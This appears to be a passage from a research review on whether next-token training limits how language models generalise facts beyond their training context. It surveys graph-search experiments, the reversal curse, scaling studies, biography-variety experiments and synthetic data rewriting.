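With standard training, every model fitted the training graphs perfectly but did about as well as guessing on new graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan checked for the shortcut by giving the trained models a random first node. The models followed that node's path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, removed the difficult choice and raised the accuracy of all three to at least 98%.

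Teacherless training often failed too, because most models could not fit the training data without the shortcut. When it did work, it worked almost perfectly. GPT-2 Large succeeded with teacherless training on graphs where GPT-Mini failed, but GPT-2 Large is both larger and pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or pretraining made the difference.

This is better evidence against the next-token objective than Macondo, because Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the objective while keeping the model and the graphs the same. Mamba also failed, so the problem is not limited to transformers. They note that they did not test very large models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. They suspect that next-token training causes a similar failure in stories, where a writer must plan the ending before writing the beginning, but they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

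The path-star failure is also only loosely linked to over-specification. In both, training provides information that is missing at test time. But the path-star model has the whole graph in its prompt and must learn a procedure, while the Macondo model must recall a fact from its weights.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the path-star result depends on fragile details of the task. Frydenlund first confirmed the failure by training small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. Even when the graphs had only nine nodes, the models did not learn the original task from 100 million examples.

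Small changes to the data then made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change was to list the edges of each path in their natural order, though still mixed in with edges from the other paths. Another was to use any node on the correct path as the target during training, instead of always the last one. In the graph above, some training questions would have 2 or 7 as the target. These questions require shorter versions of the same backward search, so the model can learn it in stages.

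The edge-following shortcut was still available after these changes, so its presence alone does not prevent learning. Frydenlund concludes that the earlier claim about next-token training is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". But none of the fixes kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs Frydenlund planned to test had only five paths of 15 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected that someone might find workarounds for this task. They argued that even then, next-token training may be less efficient than the alternatives.

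Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested the effect of scale on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% whether they increased the training data or the number of parameters. A model that also learned to predict the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples. The lack of improvement from scaling next-token training is what the view in this section predicts, though these models are tiny, with around 16 million parameters.

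Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation, which they prove for a simplified two-layer transformer. Their prompts end with the goal followed by the start node. To solve the task, the first layer should attend to the goal, and the second should find the goal in the edge list and read off the node that leads to it. But the correct next token is never the goal, so attending to the goal doesn't help the prediction until the second layer can use it. Early in training, gradient descent therefore turns the first layer's attention away from the goal. Training the model to predict the next two tokens reverses this, because the second of those tokens is the goal.

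They got a different result on branching trees, where every step of the path involves a choice and following edges is not enough. Next-token training improved on this task with both more data and more parameters, though they caution that larger models with plenty of data may have memorised all the possible trees. Even so, scale improved performance on one task and not the other under the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine whether scale helps. Training models to predict further ahead does not reliably fix the failure either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models trained to predict several tokens at once also failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes.

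Nagarajan co-authored the most telling reply, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh et al., 2025), which moved the graph from the prompt into the model's weights. The researchers trained the model on the individual edges of one fixed graph, much as a model might learn separate facts. For 75% of the goals, they also trained it to give the first node of the path, then tested it on the remaining goals.

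This time, ordinary next-token training succeeded. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models could name the correct first node on the path to a goal with up to 100% accuracy, even though they had never seen the full path. The vectors for nodes on the same path had moved close together, so the models could find the first node by its closeness to the goal. This grouping appeared even when the models trained only on single edges. No term in the loss linked the two ends of those paths, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the grouping arises.

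This is a clear counterexample to the idea that next-token training produces only the generalisations that the loss measures. It is also closer to Macondo than the original task was, since the model has to draw on facts in its weights. But on large graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train on every edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, even though the same models could connect nodes up to ten steps apart.

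### What else the failing models have in common

The models that failed the Macondo tests share more than their training objective. They are all transformers, and they all learned about the villagers through fine-tuning on a small, repetitive dataset in which each fact appears in only one context. Chiang and colleagues changed the model but never the objective, so their results cannot separate the effect of the objective from the effects of these other factors.

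The training data is a particularly strong rival explanation, because every training sentence about a villager includes a description, so the model never has to name a child without one. A useful control would be to add short sentences without descriptions for half of the villagers and test the model on the other half. The objective would stay the same, and the test facts would still appear in only one context. If the model then passed, the earlier failure would be due to a lack of practice. Berglund and colleagues tried a similar control for the reversal curse by including 30 facts in both orders, and it did not help, so this control might not help on Macondo either.

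Chiang and colleagues' own results also include evidence against blaming the objective. The small network that improved GPT-2 XL's predictions was also trained to predict next tokens in the same over-specified sentences, so a different arrangement of the network generalised better with the same objective and data.

Most of the shortfall remained even with the added network. Part of the gain may also come from averaging two sets of predictions. Averaging makes confident mistakes less extreme, which raises the average log-likelihood even if neither set is much better than the other. Chiang and colleagues say they do not understand why the added network helps.

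### How fundamental is the limit?

The phrase "fundamental limit" can cover three claims that have very different consequences for scale.

The evidence does not support the view that next-token training cannot produce this generalisation, however many parameters or how much data and computation are used. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over text, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The objective also permits the right solution for Macondo's one-child families. The graph experiments by Frydenlund and by Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that training sometimes finds solutions of this kind. Nobody has shown that it would do so for Macondo, but repeated failures in a few models cannot rule it out.

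The path-star task is evidence that next-token training is slow to produce generalisation. Frydenlund's models learned nothing useful from 100 million examples of the original task, and if the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the path, longer paths soon become impossible to learn in practice. Slowness does not explain the Macondo result, because GPT-2 XL stopped improving after 4,000 steps of training on the same sentences. More varied examples might solve that problem. Chiang and colleagues suggest that models need extra examples to separate a fact from the clutter around it, and that this may be why training takes so much text. The "fundamental limitation" they describe is therefore a limit on what model size can do alone.

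The evidence on Macondo and the reversal curse best supports the claim that next-token training does not favour generalising beyond the training context. When a fact appears in only one context, a model can tie the fact to that context without increasing its loss, and in Macondo's larger families doing so can even lower the loss. But this depends on the training text as well as the objective. If a later document mentions Sal Gougis and Montgomery without Chichester, a model that does not rely on the town will have a lower loss.

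If the objective favours neither solution, the design of the network, the way gradient descent searches and the rest of the training data determine which one the model learns. Model size can affect the first two even when the training text stays the same. The fifth step of the argument therefore fails, because a larger model could generalise better under the same objective, though only experiments can show whether it does.

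## The view that larger models generalise better

People who expect larger models to generalise better give three main reasons. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn as much from one sentence about Montgomery's parent as a small model learns from ten. They represent facts more abstractly, as a link between two people that they can recall from any wording, whereas a small model may only learn how one particular sentence ends. They have also seen more contexts, including thousands of clauses like "who used to live in Chichester" that were irrelevant to what followed. If this is right, GPT-3.5-turbo's failure in 2023 is weak evidence that later models will fail too.

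The number of contexts a model sees depends on its training text, but the claim about abstraction is about how many parameters it has. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) offers some support for that claim, reporting that a ninefold increase in parameters reorganises how models represent reasoning, though the effect varies by subject area. Most of the evidence comes from testing what models of different sizes can do.

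### Indirect questions about familiar facts

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked nine models for 1,742 facts, both directly and indirectly, in five languages. For example, they asked directly for the capital of Germany. In the indirect version, they described a traveller who arrives in Germany and heads for the capital, then asked which city the traveller is going to. They invented the travellers' names so that the models couldn't associate them with anything. The facts cover nine relations, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters.

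The table averages the nine relations equally. Scores are percentages, and the gap is the number of points lost when the question is indirect, calculated before rounding.

| Model | English, direct | English, indirect | English gap | Japanese gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 79.6 | 74.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 84.0 | 81.9 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA 8B | 84.1 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 1B | 78.4 | 74.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
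| Gemma 4B | 83.2 | 80.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 12B | 84.1 | 82.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 78.7 | 79.3 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 4B | 81.3 | 81.9 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 8B | 82.6 | 83.1 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

The gap between direct and indirect questions shrinks with size in the LLaMA and Gemma families. In English, LLaMA 3B and 8B do equally well on direct questions, but only the 8B model does as well on indirect ones, and knowing more facts can't explain that difference. Liu and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent benefit from size in the Qwen family. However, even the smallest Qwen model had no average gap in English, and the family's gap did shrink in Japanese.

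Some failures did not shrink with model size, which the averages do not show. Liu and colleagues counted the English facts that each model got right when asked directly but wrong when asked indirectly. For facts about capitals, the count fell from 33 in the smallest LLaMA model to 13 in the largest, but rose from 23 to 26 for Qwen and from 30 to 43 for Gemma.

This is good evidence that larger models, at least up to 12 billion parameters, cope better with unfamiliar questions about familiar facts. It is weaker evidence about over-specification, because the capital of Germany appears in many contexts in the training text and the test puts the clutter in the prompt. In Macondo, the only sentence that states the fact contains the clutter, and the prompt leaves it out. Larger models can also handle some kinds of extra prompt text better and others worse. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja,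 Sah and colleagues, 2026) found the largest models four times more resistant to false claims than the smallest but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens.

### Drawing conclusions from trained facts

A harder test is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model must reach a conclusion using facts that were in its training but are not in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German. They then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather, and counted a reply in German as correct.

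The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6% when the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times. It scored 2% without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it reached 17%. The researchers then added examples of other chatbots doing their own tasks and compared four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA. Accuracy rose with size in both families. This held for several prompts and for a second set of tasks, and larger models needed less data.

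Part of this improvement does not come from better generalisation from training, because smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt. When the researchers asked only for a chatbot's description, using a prompt unlike any in the training data, even the smallest models eventually did as well as possible, though they were worse at acting on the description. The Sal Gougis test requires only recall, so these results suggest that a larger model would learn faster but might not end up more accurate, provided the training data includes paraphrases. Without paraphrases, a model with 175 billion parameters failed the chatbot task.

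Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, went further by never stating the fact in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris, then asked it to name the hidden city. Across five such cities, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time on average. In other tasks, the hidden information was the bias of a coin, a mixture of two arithmetic functions or the values of some true-or-false variables.

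Treutlein and colleagues gave four tasks to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data, so its advantage did not come simply from learning the training task more accurately. This fits the idea that larger models form more abstract representations. But the researchers warn that the two models may differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and they call for more careful experiments on size.

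### When generalising goes wrong

Drawing more conclusions from each example is not always an improvement. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The data included a home city for every person but a language for only one in five. For example, Raul lives in Paris, where some of the other people speak French. The researchers tested whether the models would conclude that Raul speaks French too.

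The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability that the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The correct language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. They then repeated the test with arbitrary pairings, such as a country and a programming language, and the models often extended these as well. Gemma-2-9B gave the paired programming language an average rank of 0.19. Results varied a lot, though. When the data paired real cities with the wrong languages, Qwen-2-7B had an average rank of 4.55, about what a random ordering would give.

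Four example people per pairing were enough for the models to draw both true and false conclusions. Both came from the same ability to link things that occur together, which gives true answers when the link is real and false ones when it is an accident of the data. If larger models learn from fewer examples, they may also pick up accidental links faster, such as one between a former home and a child's name.

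Huang, Zhu and colleagues also showed that a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head can generalise in this way, so the ability does not require a large model. The network's value matrix extracts information from the tokens it attends to, and its output matrix turns that information into a prediction. When the researchers replaced the two with one combined matrix, the network could no longer generalise in this way.

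Their explanation is that gradient descent on two separate matrices favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Roughly, this means the model builds its predictions from a few shared patterns. It fits a person who lives in Paris with the same pattern as other Parisians, and so predicts that the person speaks French. Gradient descent on a single combined matrix doesn't favour shared patterns in this way and can fit each fact separately. An architectural detail can therefore determine whether a network generalises, even when its size hardly changes.

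### Combining two facts

Questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" require two facts in sequence, and are hard for models to answer without writing out the intermediate step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that neither could combine two of them without this step. The models could succeed when they had learned one of the two facts in pretraining.

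In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how much two-step information transformers of different sizes could hold. The results suggest that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing out the first step. A likely explanation is that it needs one copy for each position in the chain. A larger model has more room for second copies, but it still needs training data that leads it to learn them. Scaling may not be the only remedy. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores a new fact, and describes a way of getting Qwen2.5-7B to combine new facts without any two-step training examples.

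The most encouraging results come from facts that models learned in pretraining. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. Greenblatt also built a larger test from questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?"

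| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, these scores come from prompts that add the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on questions that needed two facts and Opus 4 scored 17%, still well above GPT-4. All the models were at or near chance on questions that needed four.

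### Scale and composition in small networks

Commercial models are hard to compare, so some researchers study small networks that they can train from scratch. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether plain networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. They built each task from a few modules in a fixed set, trained the networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. Performance on new combinations improved with the number of training tasks and, when there were enough tasks, with the number of parameters.

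The second result is a little surprising, since a bigger network also has more room to memorise. The researchers suggest that networks tend towards simpler solutions. The number of possible tasks grows as M^K, where M is the number of modules and K the number in each task, so the number of neurons needed to memorise every task grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues proved that for one broad class of tasks, the number needed to compose the modules grows only in proportion to M, so as the set of tasks grows, composing takes far fewer neurons than memorising.

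Their result holds only if the training tasks cover the space of combinations well enough. If some modules only ever appear together, the network has no basis for separating them. This matters for Macondo, where each child appears with only one description. The effect of size may also depend on the task. *COGITAO* (2025) tried to reproduce it on visual puzzles and found no significant improvement between 1 million and 25 million parameters. For language models, *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an earlier study in which increasing model size improved results with examples in the prompt, but gave flat or worse results with fine-tuning.

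### The 2023 exchange on LessWrong

In September 2023 Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the introduction of their reversal curse paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some readers had expected the largest models to avoid the problem. One argued that training compresses text into abstractions, so a large model should store the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother as a link that works in either direction. Another replied that the largest models should compress less, because they have more room. A third commenter, Gao, compared a network to a database that stores the same address separately for every person who lives there. A network might likewise store separate versions of one fact for many contexts, in which case a larger network could simply hold more versions.

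The commenter Max H questioned whether fine-tuning was a fair test of strong models. Max H argued that a strong model has already learned that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, is unknown, and that fine-tuning has to overcome this. Max H predicted that if the invented facts were part of pretraining, their order "would matter less and maybe not at all", but only for very strong models, at the level of GPT-3 or perhaps above.

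Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, offered two pieces of evidence against this view. The first was that influence functions, a method for estimating which training documents affected an output, had revealed the same failure in models better than GPT-3. The second was the paper's test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real celebrities, whose families were described in the models' pretraining data. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33%.

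The celebrity test is fairly direct evidence against the prediction, since GPT-4 was a very strong model and the order still mattered. It doesn't show that size makes no difference, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. Max H responded that the fault lay more in the training process than in the model. GPT-4 usually identified Pfeiffer's son when the prompt told it to first list famous people and their mothers, and Max H expected that a more capable model could learn to do this unprompted.

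### Is the failure too rare to matter?

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in the same discussion and questioned whether reversed questions matter. If people often ask a question, it will appear in the training data and the model can learn the answer directly. If they rarely ask it, failing on it matters little. Few people want to know, for example, who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Many relations also don't reverse. If A is the mother of B, then B is not the mother of A, so a model that reversed everything would make new mistakes.

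Evans replied that the facts most useful for new scientific work may be recent or underrated, and so rare in the training data. Branwen had also considered a stronger version of this reply, in which each reversed question may be rare but all of them together could be common enough to limit models once they have mastered the easier material. Branwen thought this more plausible but doubted that the effect was large.

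The argument from rarity is less convincing for over-specification. Very few people will ever ask about Sal Gougis, but questions about some obscure person, product or event are common. The argument also weakens the case that scale will fix the problem, because if these failures barely affect the loss, a larger model can reach a lower loss without fixing them.

### Newer models are not just larger models

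The main difficulty with this view is that comparing generations of models doesn't isolate the effect of size. Developers also change the training data and the post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies and were released years apart, so Gemini's higher score on two-fact questions could come from more parameters, better data or practice on similar problems. Newer models don't always score higher, either. Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's test.

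Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can hide a failure to generalise without removing it. Once a model has listed celebrities and their mothers, the facts are in its context, where even older models could reverse them easily. Greenblatt's test avoids this problem by requiring an immediate answer, but it cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of data and post-training. The rapid gains in AI capabilities during 2026 likewise reflect all these factors combined, and they don't show how much is due to model size.

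Even comparisons within a model family can involve differences other than size. The two smaller LLaMA models that Liu and colleagues tested come from release 3.2, while the largest comes from release 3.1.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. It includes standard transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on a trillion tokens from the same collection and tested before any post-training. In one test, three sentences each gave a person's birth year, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33%. The smaller models did not reliably beat that, but the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained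 500 tokens of background text.

The extra parameters probably did help here, but only a little, and irrelevant text undid most of the benefit. The facts were in the prompt, so the comparison tested reading, not memory. Repeating it on much larger models would be expensive, since each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu advises developers to add simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. Doing so could make a newer model generalise better than the old one without adding parameters.

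## The view that variety in the training data decides

If a few well-chosen training examples can substitute for extra parameters, size may not decide whether a model generalises. On this view, a model learns to ignore a fact's context by training on facts that recur in several contexts. Associating Montgomery with Chichester does not help a network with a second sentence that names the child but not the town. The network could still memorise the two sentences separately, so variety favours the general solution but does not guarantee it. Chiang and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that separating a fact from redundant detail takes more examples.

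The weaker version of this view is that a model can easily retrieve a fact once that fact has appeared in several contexts in the training data. This helps little with facts about a person mentioned only in one obituary. The stronger version is that training on some facts in many contexts changes how a model handles all facts, including those that appear only once.

### One biography or five

The view rests mostly on experiments that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li ran in 2023, in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, using one of about fifty templates for each sentence.

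They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on only these biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the model predicted the attributes in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, account for more than half of that score.

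The results changed a great deal when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The amount of training was the same in every row. Each run covered each person about 540 times, so a model with five biographies per person saw each biography about 108 times. More exposure to the facts therefore can't explain the gain.

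Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording, but variety across the dataset as a whole was not enough. The dataset behind the 4.4% result contained facts in every possible order, but each person's facts appeared in only one, and accuracy fell. Accuracy rose to 70% when the same facts about each person were repeated in new orders.

To see what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the vectors that the model computed partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time before the word immediately preceding the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In effect, the model had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, rather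 than that Anya Forger does. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly before the text had given any attribute.

This is over-specification in a much larger dataset than Macondo. The birth date, university and employer were independent random draws, so none of them has any bearing on the others. The failure arose in pretraining, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of fine-tuning. Varying the biographies nearly removed it.

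Adding parameters did not fix the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a 682-million-parameter model on one biography per person, with 1,350 passes over each, and it too failed to answer questions about people who were not covered in fine-tuning. That model is tiny by current standards and had trained on no other text, whereas a commercial model has already trained on far more text in which facts recur before it is given a new biography.

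### Help from other people's biographies

The ambitious version of the view requires that varied wording of some facts also help a model with other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding biographies of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data. Each celebrity had five varied biographies, while everyone in the original group still had only one. With the model fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When the language model Llama wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

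This is the most hopeful result in the literature for rare facts. It suggests that training on many accounts of presidents and actors could make it easier for a model to use a private person's only obituary.

However, the model still struggled when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books. One possible reason is that Wikipedia has many biographies but usually only one full account of each life. The benefit of the celebrity biographies also shrank when their format differed from that of the other biographies, for instance when the celebrities' sentences were in random order and everyone else's were in a fixed order. Varied text about famous people might therefore do little to help a model use an obscure fact from a product manual.

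Timing mattered as well. In another run, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the questions about half of the people into pretraining, alongside one biography of each person. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, compared with 9.7% when the same kind of questions came after pretraining. Questions made up four-fifths of the training text in that run, which is very different from real pretraining, but the comparison supports their advice to add variety before or during pretraining instead of leaving it to fine-tuning.

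### Learning a request form before the facts

A wrong answer in these experiments could mean that the model had learned the fact only weakly or had not learned to retrieve it from a question. Chaemin Jang, Jihee Kim and Dongman Lee separated the two possibilities in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026) by training models in two stages.

Most of their tests used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and invented countries with invented capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts in five forms: a plain statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command. Another copy trained on the same facts and the same total amount of text, but only as plain statements. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text that gave 1,000 new facts, the target facts, only in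 the form "The capital of X is Y".

Jang and colleagues then asked each copy for 300 of the target facts in eight ways. The table gives the percentage of capitals that each copy produced exactly, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5 | 80.1 |
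| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X capital:" | 0.0 | 22.7 |

Both copies retrieved the target facts equally well when prompted in the form they had trained on. But when prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", one copy retrieved none of them and the other nearly all. Since the second stage was identical for both, the difference must come from earlier training, before the target facts appeared.

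Jang and colleagues extended the second-stage training on the facts from 1,200 updates to 4,800, but the statement-only copy still scored zero on the list entry in every run.

The 97.7% looks less impressive given that the list entry differs from the first-stage label form only by its dash. Five-form training brought only modest gains on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage form. The model seems to have learned to respond to certain endings rather than to handle any wording.

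First-stage training helped even when its facts were false. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the two requests ending in "of X:" averaged 68%, compared with 1% after training on statements alone. First-stage training on currencies brought it to 94%, but the two datasets differed in size and in the forms they used, so the gap may not be due to the wrong answers. The wrong-answer data gave each pairing only in the label form, so the gain over 1% can't have come from seeing the same fact in different forms. Practice with the label form must have produced at least part of it.

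Jang and colleagues left the five forms out of the first stage of training, then rewrote a small share of the target facts in those forms and tested the rest. Rewriting 1% of the facts, about ten, raised accuracy on the list entry from zero to 12%, and rewriting 5% raised it to 38%. Rewording 5% of the facts as different plain statements raised it to only 0.3%.

### The state just before the answer

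Jang and colleagues traced the failures to the last few words of the request. Replacing the colon at the end of the list entry with "is" raised the score of the copy trained only on statements from zero to 95%. Across sixteen requests, average accuracy was 2% when only the last token matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did.

Unrelated text further back made almost no difference. When the researchers put the same irrelevant 30-token passage before each request, the forms that had worked still worked and the others still failed. So irrelevant context is not always harmful. The passage differs from Macondo's descriptions in two ways that may matter. It was present only at test time, and it was the same for every fact, so a model could not have used it to tell one answer from another.

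The effect of the final words also cannot explain the Macondo results. Macondo's test sentences end in "is the parent of", as its training sentences do, yet GPT-2 XL fell well short of the ideal, even when a parent had only one child. Sensitivity to the form of a request and dependence on surrounding detail are therefore separate problems, and variety that fixes one may not fix the other.

The sensitivity to final words led Jang and colleagues to examine what they call the context state, the network's internal vector at the last position before the answer. In one experiment, they gave the statement-only copy the list entry but replaced its context state with the one from "The capital of X is", which raised accuracy from zero to 96%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on the plain statement from almost 100% to 2%.

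A replacement context state taken from a request about a different country still restored 95% of answers, and one from a request about a currency restored nearly as many. A random vector of the same size restored none. The useful part of the state is therefore closer to a general signal that makes the network produce its stored fact about the country in the prompt, and can't be the answer itself.

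In the last experiment, Jang and colleagues trained the model on ordinary statements of the target facts while shifting its context state towards the states that other request forms produce. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94%, compared with 2% after normal training and 10% after random shifts.

This result complicates the view that variety in the training data decides whether a model generalises, because all three cases used the same text and differed in the model's internal state as it learned each fact. Rewriting the text is one way to vary that state, and changing the training method can be another.

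### How the gap differs between models

Jang and colleagues repeated the two-stage experiment on three other models. The table shows the percentage of capitals retrieved.

| Model | List entry, statements only | List entry, five forms | "The capital of X:", statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.0 | 97.7 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0 | 99.7 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8 | 99.7 | 12.5 |
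| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 99.7 | 48.2 |

The two Pythia models offer the best comparison of size because they belong to one family. More than tripling the parameters raised accuracy on the list entry by only four points, though the gain on "The capital of X:" was larger. When the researchers trained on capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together, the larger Pythia did better on the list entry for all five.

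Qwen2.5-1.5B is about the same size as Pythia-1.4B but scored 56 points higher on the list entry. This suggests that a model's earlier training can matter more than a moderate increase in size. The evidence is weak, because the models differ in design as well as training data, and Llama-3.2-1B scored about as low as Pythia-1.4B. For every model, the five-form stage had a far larger effect than any difference in size.

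None of these models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues say that larger models, different pretraining and training to follow instructions may all change the effect. A much larger model may already have learned to use so many request forms that a five-form stage would add nothing.

### Rewriting documents before training

If generalisation depends on variety in the training data, developers can add variety by having one language model rewrite the training documents for another. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares formats for the rewritten text, including question-and-answer pairs, textbook passages, lists, tables and tutorials. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a project that expanded 178 clinical guidelines from 5.4 million tokens to about 70 million by turning them into paraphrases, encyclopedia articles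 and questions. Using four models instead of one to rewrite the documents substantially improved the results, though this may be partly because four models produced more text.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of rewriting on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They took 3,449 questions about obscure facts and the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, then generated about four billion words from those articles for each kind of rewriting. In Active Reading, the method they propose, a model first generates ways to study each document, such as drawing a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then writes training text that applies them.

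| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No further training, but the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

The Active Reading score comes from a version in which the model that writes the training text is given information about the kind of test. A version without that information scored 63.3%. Paraphrasing stopped helping early as the amount of text grew, which Lin and colleagues think is because a model can produce only so many rewordings of a document. Scores with generated questions levelled off later, while those with Active Reading were still improving at four billion words.

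Lin and colleagues then applied the method to the whole of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens. It answered factual questions better than the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. This is among the strongest evidence for training text over size, but the smaller model had the advantage of intensive training on the encyclopedia that contains many of the answers. The gains also depended on the training setup. In an earlier trial, adding sixteen times as many articles substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions, and they recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text.

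In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which rewritings complement one another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on text derived from 265 fictional stories and tested it on questions about the stories. Combining three styles of rewritten document barely improved on the best single style. Combining documents with questions and answers worked much better, and accuracy kept rising as they added more text.

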